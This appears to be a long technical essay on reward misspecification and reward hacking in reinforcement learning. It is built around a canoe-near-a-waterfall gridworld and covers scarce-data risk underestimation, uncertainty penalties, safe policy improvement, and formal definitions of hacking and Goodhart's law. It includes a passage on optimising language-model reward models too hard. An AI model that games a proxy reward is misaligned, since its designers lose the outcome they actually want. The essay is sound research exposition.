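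The stated aim is to get near the waterfall without falling down. A reader who knew only this aim would not expect a canoeist who goes over every 13 steps to count as optimal, and would probably prefer the one in lane 2. The aim could also be read, though, as loose shorthand for the scoring rule.

Some later authors also changed the reward. Kaiser and colleagues tried a version that penalises a high chance of a drop, which lowered the drop rate from 21.8% to 18.9% and the average reward from 2.32 to 2.17. They present it as a way to get a more conservative policy, not as a correction, so it is weak evidence that they thought the original reward was wrong. The large penalty in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* is stronger evidence, because that paper classes the waterfall as unsafe.

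Even the formal safety condition doesn't match the paper's stated aim. It says that the canoeist must not go over the waterfall *until* reaching a square next to it, so a canoeist who touches position 4 once and goes over on the next step has satisfied it. Specifying "near and dry" formally is harder than it sounds, and an added penalty or safety condition is a new proxy that also needs checking.

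Knox and colleagues propose several checks that bear on the dispute and don't involve training a learner. One is to find two outcomes that people would confidently rank and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. The drifter and the canoeist who aims for 1 suit this check well because they have the same average position and differ only in their falls. A designer who doesn't care which of them is in the boat can accept position as the true reward, but one who prefers the second canoeist, even slightly, wants something that position leaves out.

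That check shows whether the reward leaves out a harm but not how large the harm is. To estimate its size, Knox and colleagues compare a certain outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, and find the probability at which the reward makes them equal. For a car, the certain outcome is staying parked, and the gamble is a drive that may end in a crash. For the river, the designer can similarly ask whether they would accept about four more falls in every 100 steps to gain a third of a unit of average position. A designer who would accept this puts the extra harm of a fall below about 9 units and should prefer lane 3 to lane 2. If the trade is unacceptable, the designer should not use position as the reward on this river.

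Whether the omission matters depends on what the canoe stands for. For comparing models of turbulence, the position reward is fine. If the river is practice for controlling a gas turbine, where a fall might correspond to an emergency shutdown, nine units is very little to lose for a fall and the omission is serious. The reward can also be incomplete but do little harm. If the penalty for a fall is 1 unit, for example, the canoeist who maximises position loses only about 0.08 units per step to falls, so even a perfect reward could not improve the score by much more than that.

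## How scarce data makes the edge look safe

A learner with a limited record of past trips may send the canoe over the waterfall far too often, even when the reward penalises falls correctly, because some of its estimates of the chance of a fall will be too low by luck. On the slow bank of the 25-square river, drifting at position 2 carries a 1/7 chance of a fall. The probability that ten recorded tries contain no fall is $(6/7)^{10}$, or 21%. For twenty tries, it is 4.6%.

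Choosing between strokes makes the problem worse. At position 2, drifting, steering right and steering left into the bank each have a 1/7 chance of ending in a fall. With ten recorded tries of each, every estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three averages 5.7%, less than half the true 14.3%. At least one of the three strokes has no recorded falls 51% of the time, and it then looks as safe as paddling upstream, which can't end in a fall from there. When a learner compares many strokes and picks the one with the best record, its choice is partly due to luck.

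Overestimating the risk of a fall does less harm than underestimating it. If a stroke's record happens to contain too many falls, the learner avoids that stroke and may end up in a somewhat worse position. When the estimated risk is too low, the learner steers the canoe to the dangerous spot, and a learner with a fixed record gets no new trips that would expose the mistake.

Scarce data does the most damage where a lucky record leads the model to overestimate the reward by a lot. On the last square of the fast bank, even the hardest backstroke ends in a fall 45% of the time, and a canoeist who keeps paddling back goes over after about 2.7 steps on average. Three recorded tries of that stroke include no fall 16% of the time. In a model built from such a record, the canoeist can stay near the edge indefinitely by paddling back. If all three tries left the canoe on the same square, the model's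 estimated return from there is 80 with a discount factor of 0.95, the highest possible on this grid. The best policy actually earns 43.1 from the start. The learner would therefore send the canoe all the way across the river to a square where it soon falls.

### The border phenomenon

Hans and Udluft found this failure on their larger grids. Each learner had to work out a policy from a fixed record of a canoeist paddling at random. The standard learner treated its estimated probabilities as exact, so it headed for the waterfall when the record suggested a low chance of falling there, although the true chance was high. Hans and Udluft take the name "border-phenomenon" from Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz (2008), but their explanation doesn't depend on a border. The problem arises wherever a learner has few observations of states that may offer a high reward. On the river, random paddling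 leaves most of the observations near the start, while the highest rewards are at the other end.

Their remedy is to mark down strokes whose value is uncertain. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated return from making stroke $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and let $\sigma_Q(s,a)$ be the uncertainty of that estimate. The learner picks the stroke with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\sigma_Q(s,a).$$

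Setting $\xi$ to 0 gives the standard learner, and higher values make the learner more cautious. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value of a fixed policy exceeds this lowered estimate about 69% of the time when $\xi$ is 0.5, and 84% of the time when it is 1.

To find $\sigma_Q$, Hans and Udluft use the rule that physicists use to carry measurement errors through a calculation. Position fixes the canoeist's reward, so the only errors are in the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. Writing $r$ for the reward on a step, $V(s')$ for the estimated return from the next state and $\sigma_V(s')$ for its uncertainty, the rule gives

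$$\sigma_Q(s,a)^2 = \sum_{s'} \big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)^2\, \sigma_{\hat P}(s'|s,a)^2 + \sum_{s'} \big(\gamma \hat P(s'|s,a)\big)^2\, \sigma_V(s')^2.$$

The first sum is the uncertainty about where this stroke leads, weighted by how much the return depends on it. The second is the uncertainty passed back from later squares. The learner recalculates the values and the uncertainties in every round of planning, and applies the penalty each time it updates the policy. Applying the penalty only once, at the end, would account for the uncertainty of only one step. The formula is fast but approximate because it ignores correlations between errors. On the 100-square river it took 0.034 seconds, against about 1,100 seconds for a version that tracked the correlations.

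The penalty depends on a sensible estimate of the uncertainty. The usual formula for the error of an observed frequency gives zero when every try had the same outcome. After ten tries without a fall, a stroke's estimated fall chance and its uncertainty would both be zero, so the penalty would vanish just where the learner needed it. Hans and Udluft recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a weak assumption that other outcomes are possible. On the 25-square river, a stroke has about five possible next squares. If ten tries never reach one of them, its estimated chance is 1.3%, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points. The estimated chance is still far below 1/7, but the penalty no longer vanishes.

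On the river, a $\xi$ of 0.5 reduced the number of poor policies and also raised the average reward, although guarding against bad outcomes usually lowers average performance. This is probably because the penalty is largest where records are few, so it lowers the values that luck can inflate most. Raising $\xi$ to 1 made poor policies rarer still but lowered the average somewhat. With few records and a high $\xi$, the learner did worse because uncertainty affected its choices more than reward did. It favored strokes that appeared often in the records, most of which were near the start, where the reward is low.

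Hans and Udluft also found that policies that mixed their strokes at random beat fixed ones in every experiment. Randomising gains nothing when the probabilities are exact, but it helps when they are estimated because the canoeist doesn't rely entirely on one estimate that may be wrong.

A learner that can make new trips can instead explore the strokes it is uncertain about. A year later, Hans and Udluft did this in *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by making $\xi$ negative, so that uncertainty counts in a stroke's favour. They tested the method on two other small tasks. On a real river, the learner would have to go over the waterfall to learn that it is dangerous.

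### A model with no room for a fall

A grid learner estimates each square separately, so it needs data from every square. On the continuous river, researchers instead fit a model that uses data from each position to estimate nearby ones. This requires less data, but depending on its form, the model can miss the waterfall.

Depeweg and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 2,500 random transitions each, then used each model to train a policy. Their reward is the position minus 5, so scores closer to zero are better. The squared error measures how far a model's average prediction was from the real outcome along the river. The log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to what really happened, and higher is better.

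| Model | Average reward | Average position | Squared error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −3.05 | 1.95 | 1.359 | −1.722 |
| Ordinary neural network | −2.71 | 2.29 | 1.289 | −1.755 |
| Bayesian neural network | −2.37 | 2.63 | 1.347 | −1.057 |
| Near-optimal planner, for comparison | −2.34 | 2.66 | – | – |

The Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. It also has an extra random input, so it can predict quite different outcomes for the same stroke from the same place. The policy it produced came within 0.03 of the planner's score. The ordinary network had the smallest squared error but produced a much worse policy, so anyone choosing a model by its average error would have picked the wrong one.

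The average hides the fall because it lies between two very different outcomes. A neutral stroke from $x = 2.5$ on the fast bank is equally likely to leave the canoe just short of the waterfall or send it over and back to the start. The average of these outcomes is 2.4 units down the river and halfway across it, where the water is fairly manageable. A model with a single peak therefore predicts that the canoe will end up around the middle of the river. Its estimate of the next reward may be exactly right, but every later step in the plan starts from a place where the canoe won't be.

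A model that can represent two outcomes can still produce poor policies if it is fitted badly. Depeweg and colleagues trained the same kind of Bayesian network with variational Bayes, a common approximation, and its policies averaged only −2.67, with much more variation between runs.

Kaiser and colleagues needed only about 250 transitions, a tenth of what the model-free method needed, because their model had separate parts for the current, the turbulence and the chance of a fall. The data has no labels for falls, so the model estimates how likely each transition is to have been a fall. They counted a policy as successful if it scored above 2.2, compared with about 1.5 for random strokes.

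The figure of 250 is probably optimistic for a real application. Kaiser and colleagues drew their transitions evenly from the whole river, so the edge was as well covered as the start. A record from random paddling, or from a cautious canoeist, would have far fewer observations near the waterfall. The experts also knew in advance that the river had two kinds of outcome, and a learner can't discover this from a record with no falls in it.

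### What more data removes

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be made exact by splitting a variance. Suppose a record leaves two models equally plausible. In one, paddling back from position 4 on the slow bank never ends in a fall, and in the other it does so 2/7 of the time. Count a fall as 1 and anything else as 0. The overall chance is 1/7, so the total variance is $\frac{1}{7} \cdot \frac{6}{7} = \frac{6}{49}$, and it divides into

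$$\frac{6}{49} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{49}}_{\text{models disagree}} + \underbrace{\frac{5}{49}}_{\text{average noise within a model}}.$$

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If the learner gathers enough data to know that the chance is 1/7, the epistemic part drops to zero and the aleatoric part rises to 6/49. This does not help the canoeist predict the next stroke.

Hans and Udluft's penalty covers only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulates. If the reward depends only on position, a learner with enough data will still learn the policy that goes over the waterfall on 7.8% of steps.

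Epistemic uncertainty depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn as well as on how scarce the data are. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 transitions from random paddling. Data were scarcest at the upstream end of the fast bank, but epistemic uncertainty was highest at the downstream end, by the waterfall. A canoe that goes over the waterfall reappears at the start, and that jump takes more examples to learn than the upstream boundary, where a canoe pushed past the end just stops.

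Learners then chose which transitions to observe next. After 150 rounds, a learner guided by epistemic uncertainty reached a log-likelihood of 1.18 on new data, and one guided by total uncertainty reached 0.57. Total uncertainty is also high wherever the water is merely rough, so a learner guided by it can end up in places where another observation adds little.

The same paper shows a planner exploiting errors in its model on a simulator of industrial machinery. A policy trained without any penalty looked good in the learned model, but after about 20 steps its real costs rose well above the predicted ones. Penalising epistemic uncertainty brought the predicted costs close to the real ones and lowered the real costs. Adding a penalty for noise made performance worse on this simulator. On a wind turbine simulator, where turbulence strongly affected the cost, the best trade-offs came from policies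 that avoided noise. A designer therefore has reason to set the two penalties separately.

### Staying close to a known policy

A company with a working controller may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. Safe policy improvement methods are meant for this case. Scholl and colleagues compared such methods on the 25-square river in 10,000 runs, using records produced by their hand-written baseline.

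Some of the methods penalise uncertain strokes, as Hans and Udluft do. The simplest, RaMDP, subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N}$ from the reward, where $N is the number of times that stroke appears in the record for that square. Scholl and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2, so a stroke seen four times loses 1 unit and one seen a hundred times loses 0.2. Other methods restrict the policy. In the basic version, SPIBB, the learner must keep the baseline's probability for any stroke with too few records and may change only the rest.

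RaMDP had the best mean return on the river, and the restricting methods did best over the worst 1% of runs. This makes sense because a penalised stroke can still be chosen if its recorded results are lucky enough, while a restricted learner can't switch to it. A learner that ignored uncertainty did worse than several of the safer methods even on mean return, in line with Hans and Udluft's result, and its returns over the worst 1% of runs were too low to fit on the chart.

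In its original form, Hans and Udluft's rule sometimes picked strokes that the record did not contain, and Scholl and colleagues had to forbid these strokes to get good results.

Getting good results in tests takes far less data than guaranteeing them. SPIBB performed best when the learner could change a stroke's probability after eight records. A stroke with a 1/7 chance of a fall shows none in eight tries 29% of the time, so a threshold this low can't rule out an unlucky choice. For 95% confidence that the new policy's return is no more than 8 below the baseline's return of about 30, the theory requires about two million records of a stroke on a square before the learner may change its probability there. The river has 125 such combinations of stroke and square. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of guarantees because it would only have returned the baseline.

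They did test two other methods: their own, which limits changes to the baseline more tightly where data are thin, and Hans and Udluft's rule with a large $\xi$. Both used settings meant to make their guarantees hold in at least 99% of runs. The baseline scored 29.5 in this test, where the best possible return is 43.1.

| Recorded steps | Penalty rule: worst 1% | Penalty rule: guaranteed | Limited changes: worst 1% | Limited changes: guaranteed |
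|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| 50,000 | 29.7 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 21.5 |
| 500,000 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 21.5 |

With 50,000 steps of data, an average of 400 for each stroke on each square, the penalty rule still only reproduced the baseline without its random strokes. With 500,000 steps, it did much better. Its guarantee is less strict than it looks because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve and ignores correlations between them. All the guarantees held in every run, which suggests that they require more data than necessary.

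*More for Less* reduces the data requirement by changing the proof. The older theory allows for a stroke that could lead to any square on the river, and the number of records required grows roughly in proportion to the number of squares. The newer proof treats each outcome as a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "did the canoe land here or somewhere else?", and the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. For the 25-square river, the new formula requires about 1.2 million records instead of two million for the same guarantee. The reduction is much larger on bigger problems, but *More for Less* still describes the numbers as infeasible in practice.

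Prior knowledge can make up for some of the missing data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the learner already knows which moves are possible and which states are unsafe, so a fall that is missing from the record still counts as possible. When the record was small, using this knowledge to rule out strokes generally improved both the average result and the results in the worst 1% of runs.

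## When a proxy reward and the true reward diverge

Maximising position can lower the true reward, even for a learner with the exact transition probabilities. Suppose the true reward is position minus 100 units for each fall, but the learner receives only position. The four slow-bank policies worked out earlier then score as follows.

| Policy on the slow bank | Average position | Falls per 100 steps | True score |
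|---|---|---|---|
| Always paddle back | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Aim for 0 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Aim for 1 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Always drift | 1.14 | 9.18 | −8.04 |

Because the penalty is 100, the true score is the average position minus the falls per 100 steps. A canoeist who switches from constant back-paddling to aiming for 0 gains 0.74 units of position but has 0.33 more falls, so the true score rises. Aiming for 1 gains another 0.19 units but adds 0.68 falls, which makes the true score lower than with constant back-paddling. Drifting adds another 8.16 falls and doesn't improve the average position. The position reward doesn't distinguish between aiming for 1 and drifting, so a learner that maximises it could finish with either true score.

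### Rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain this kind of rise and fall with geometry, and the slow bank is simple enough to draw. Each policy is a point, with average position on the horizontal axis and falls per 100 steps on the vertical axis. The canoeist can reach every point in between by choosing strokes at random in the right proportions, so the slow-bank policies fill a polygon. The policies with the fewest falls for their position lie along its lower right edge. That edge runs from always paddling back, through aiming for −1 and aiming for 0, to aiming for 1.

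Each reward is a direction in this picture. The position reward points straight right. The true reward points right and down at 45 degrees, because one unit of position is worth the same as one fewer fall per 100 steps. A learner that starts with the policy of always paddling back can't move straight right, because policies with a higher position all have more falls. It has to move along the edge, which gets steeper at each corner.

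Whether the slide helps depends on the angle between the two rewards, here 45 degrees, and the angle between the proxy and a line pointing outwards at right angles to the edge. The true reward falls wherever the first angle is larger than the second.

| Stretch of the edge | Angle between position and the perpendicular | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always paddle back to aim for −1 | 81° | 0.20 to 0.46 |
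| Aim for −1 to aim for 0 | 57° | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Aim for 0 to aim for 1 | 16° | 0.61 to 0.12 |

A penalty of 200 would tilt the true reward down to 63 degrees, and the decline would begin one corner earlier, where the canoeist aims for −1. Counting falls per 1,000 steps would change all the angles, but not which angle is larger on any stretch.

The full occupancy measure on the 25-square river has 125 entries, one for each stroke on each square. The canoe has to arrive at each square as often as it leaves, and these conditions leave 100 dimensions in which policies can differ. The occupancy measures of all policies form a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and each corner corresponds to a policy with one chosen stroke for each square. The score $J_R(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is still the sum of the rewards weighted by the entries of the occupancy measure,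 so each reward is a direction in this space too.

A fall penalty can be treated as a reward that depends only on the square and the stroke, because each stroke on each square has a fixed chance of a fall. To compare two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues first discard any part that no policy can affect, such as a constant added at every step, and then measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

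A learner that starts from a random policy begins inside the polytope. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both scores. When the learner reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, and it may turn many more times. On the steepest path, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path therefore turns further away from the proxy's direction, and each turn brings a higher risk that the true reward starts to fall. A designer may see both rewards improve for a long time before the true reward declines.

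A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a decline in true reward less likely but doesn't limit its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which an agent can wait at an intermediate state or go on to a goal with a large reward. Going to the goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for each step at the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there. The angle between the two rewards is small, but the corners that maximize them are far apart.

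### How often the drop occurs

To estimate how common the drop is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small tasks of four kinds: plain grids, grids with a cliff along one side, tasks with random transition probabilities, and branching trees. The cliff grids most resemble the waterfall problem, because any move next to the cliff had a 50% chance of ending in it. For each task, the researchers drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing proportions of the other.

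They then optimised each proxy at increasing levels of pressure, in two ways. In one, the learner received a bonus for acting randomly, which the researchers reduced in steps. In the other, it picked each action with a probability that depended on the action's value, and the preference for better actions grew stronger. They scaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The size of the drop was the best true score along the way minus the true score at full pressure. (The printed formula subtracts them in the opposite order.)

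The true score dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The researchers chose which tasks to generate, so this figure is weak evidence about how often real projects will have this problem. Some of the proxies were mostly made up of the true reward, and random rewards may not resemble the ones a designer would write. The figure also excludes proxies whose true score rises and then levels off far below the best possible. Drops were less severe for learners with low discount factors.

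Whether the true score rises before it drops also depends on where the learner starts. A slow-bank canoeist who drifts, holds and paddles back with equal probability has an average position of 0.73 and 2.56 falls per 100 steps, for a true score of −1.83. Suppose a learner starts there and gradually shifts to the strokes that are best for position, choosing evenly between tied strokes. Its true score drops throughout training and ends at −3.96. With a penalty of 100 units per fall, random paddling is already too risky, so any shift downstream lowers the true score, and there is no early improvement to mislead the designer. If the penalty were less than about 16 units, the same training would end with a higher true score than it began with.

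### Why almost every pair of rewards conflicts

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: could a change that improves the proxy score ever lower the true score? They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no two policies meet this condition, the rewards are *unhackable*. Two policies may still tie under one reward and differ under the other.

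Some unhackable pairs are of little use. Two *equivalent* rewards rank all policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the true reward. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same score, so it can't contradict anything but can't guide a learner either. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no other unhackable pairs when the learner can choose from all policies, including random ones. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.)

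The proof depends on scores being linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose neither reward is trivial. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the two rewards, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and consider moving an occupancy measure in the direction $d = u_1 - u_2$. Then

$$u_1 \cdot d = 1 - \cos\theta, \qquad u_2 \cdot d = \cos\theta - 1.$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the move raises the first score and lowers the second, so the two scores rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. A policy that gives every stroke some probability lies inside the polytope, so a small enough move in any direction leads to another real policy. If $\theta$ is zero, the rewards are equivalent.

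The same argument works for any set of policies that includes even a tiny solid region of the polytope. Skalse and colleagues use it to show that restricting the policies to those close to the best under a reward, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not make a proxy safe.

On the slow bank, the proxy and true rewards rank aiming for 0 and aiming for 1 in opposite orders when the penalty for a fall is 100 units. According to the theorem, they must disagree in this way about some pair of policies for any penalty above zero. By randomising a little, a canoeist can get 99% of the way from aiming for 0 to aiming for 1, with an average position of 1.141 and about one fall per 100 steps. With a penalty of 0.05, the drifter has an average position 0.002 units higher than this canoeist's but a true score 0.002 units lower. The rewards are therefore formally hackable, though few designers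 would care about a difference that small.

The result changes if the learner can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those with a fixed stroke on each square. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then always a useful proxy that never contradicts the true reward and is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the occupancy measures of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

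Position is a proxy of this kind on the slow bank if the penalty is small enough. A tiny penalty separates policies that tie on position, such as drifting and aiming for 1, but can't outweigh a real difference in position. A penalty of two units per fall is already too large. A canoeist who aims for 1 but also paddles back at position 2 has an average position of 1.05 and 0.68 falls per 100 steps, for a true score of 1.03. The drifter has a higher average position but a true score of 0.96.

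Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true score the same as the reverse, although the former is often harmless because the learner is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Even when a pair of rewards is hackable, a particular learner may not end up with the worse policy.

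The definition also connects wrong rewards to wrong models of the river, which can result from scarce data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces the two rewards with two sets of transition probabilities and looks for policies whose ranking reverses between them. Suppose a bold policy ranks above a cautious one under a model built from a lucky record, but the cautious policy is actually better. A reward that is higher for whatever the bold policy does more often than the cautious one would produce the same wrong ranking on the real river.

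The reverse isn't always possible, because a reward can cause some mistakes that no error in the model can. Models also lack the guarantee that rewards have for finite lists of policies, so even on a short list, there may be no useful imperfect model that avoids every conflict.

### Hacking relative to a known policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that almost no practical proxy could pass the test set by Skalse and colleagues. They also want a definition to exclude rewards that nobody would reasonably offer as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, even though a learner trained on that reward would do terribly.

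Their definition starts from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. In a traffic task, for example, it could be typical human driving. A reward $\tilde R$ qualifies as a proxy for the true reward $R$ only if the two have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - \tilde m)(R - m)\big]}{\tilde\sigma\,\sigma} > 0.$$

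Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the mean rewards under the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Applying the definition to long-run averages on the slow bank, with a penalty of 100 units for a fall, gives very different results depending on the reference policy.

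| Reference policy | Correlation between position and true reward |
|---|---|
| Always paddle back | 0.75 |
| Aim for 0 | 0.18 |
| Aim for 1 | −0.26 |
| Always drift | −0.95 |

Position is a good proxy for a canoeist who always paddles back. That canoeist is at position 4 on only one step in 1,421, so the danger there hardly affects the correlation between position and the true reward. A canoeist who aims for position 1 is at position 4 on one step in 14, and the correlation becomes negative. If the reference policy is always to paddle back, maximising position on this bank counts as hacking, because the true score falls from 0.20 to at most 0.12. Position isn't a proxy when the reference policy is to aim for position 1.

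Skalse and colleagues count several cases as reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues don't. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 50 units and the reference policy is always to paddle back, which has a true score of 0.20. A learner that moves from aiming for 0 to aiming for 1 gains position while its true score drops from 0.78 to 0.63. The two rewards conflict over that move, but the learner still does much better than the reference policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking. They also exclude any proxy reward that isn't positively correlated with the true reward, however badly optimizing it turns out.

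The reverse can also happen. Suppose a fall costs 40 units and the reference policy is to aim for 1, which makes the correlation 0.38. A learner that maximises position could drift, and its true score would be −2.53 instead of 0.73. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as hacking. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the two policies don't conflict because they tie on position, and the rewards are hackable only because of other pairs of policies.

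*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the correlation-based definition as the less strict of the two. It is probably also more useful to a designer who has a working controller and wants to know whether training will make things worse. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy reduced the true reward below that policy's level.

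The correlation between the proxy and true rewards covers only the places that the reference policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere, and that strong optimisation may lead a learner to those places. A high correlation measured on cautious canoe trips is therefore poor evidence that the proxy matches the true reward near the edge of the waterfall.

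### When the reward leaves something out

A reward for position ignores falls, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. If the robot's changes eventually settle, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because giving up a little of an omitted attribute always makes room for more of an included one.

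One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four amounts can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

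In that version the loss has a limit, because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can create the second condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less to the designer while well-being keeps falling.

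A reward can leave out some details without doing harm. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both of the other rooms. Their rule of thumb is that all the omitted details together should matter less than any single detail in the reward. By that standard, a fall with a penalty of 100 units is far too important to leave out, because position never exceeds 4.

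The river only partly fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A canoeist on the slow bank can't fall on more than about 9% of steps, so the loss is limited. Their assumption about trade-offs also fails at the end of the polygon's edge, because the canoeist can gain position by accepting more falls only up to an aim of 1.

### When the error has heavy tails

A proxy can also contain random error. Let the proxy score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an option and $X$ is the error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with a proxy score of 10 then has an expected true value of 5, because value and error each account for half the score on average. Picking options with higher scores keeps raising the expected true value, but only by half a point for each extra point of score.

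In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that selecting for a high proxy score can fail to raise the true value when the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the true value is independent of the error and has a much lighter tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that reach it approaches the average for all options. An extreme score then almost always results from an extreme error, so it carries almost no information about the true value. They prove a related result for learners that are penalized for straying from a reference policy.

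El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the error. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails is an example of the weak law, since the true value ends up no better than average. The slow bank with a penalty of 100 for falling is an example of the strong law, since pushing position beyond the policy that aims for 0 does harm.

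Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2 for options with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value and has no heavy tail. But the highest scores come almost entirely from options worth at most 1, so harder selection takes the expected true value to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best options in that range are the likeliest to reach a very high score.)

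This kind of dependence causes the problem on the river. Position has no random error and stays between 0 and 4, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The missing fall penalty is also bounded, but it grows as the canoe nears the edge, where the position reward is highest. As a result, the drifter gets a true score of −8.04 even without extreme values.

Kwa and colleagues suspect something similar in language models. The reward models they tested, which score text for quality, mostly appeared to have light tails, but other researchers had found that optimising such scores too hard lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains this, though they allow that stronger search methods might find heavy tails.

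### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Later papers often use these names, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives a short definition of each.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the highest proxy scores partly reflect something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The usual correction is to treat an outstanding score as partly luck and expect less from it. This would help a learner with few records, which tends to pick the stroke with the luckiest results, but it wouldn't help with position, because the simulator measures that exactly.

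In the *extremal* variant, optimisation leads outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The canoeist fits this variant best. Near the start, a higher position is mostly a gain, and the correlation for a canoeist who always paddles back is 0.75. Closer to the edge, the losses from falls outweigh the gain from the extra position, and the correlation is negative. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger. A designer who had watched only cautious canoeists would have little warning of this change.

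*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. This variant fits the canoeist poorly, since moving downstream does bring the canoe closer to the edge, which is half of the stated aim. It would fit a coach who used position to judge skill, because drifting downstream doesn't make a beginner a better paddler.

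The *adversarial* variant requires someone who games the measure. Nobody does so in the canoeist task, because the water has no aims and the canoeist can't interfere with how the simulator records position. The British borrowers are a closer match, since they redeposited their loans for profit and so inflated the money supply.

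## Other control tasks rewarded by a simple measurement

In most of the well-known control tasks with a bad reward, the learner finds a way to raise the measurement without doing the task. The canoeist's case is different because getting near the waterfall is half the aim, and the turbulence there causes the harm.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they first rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

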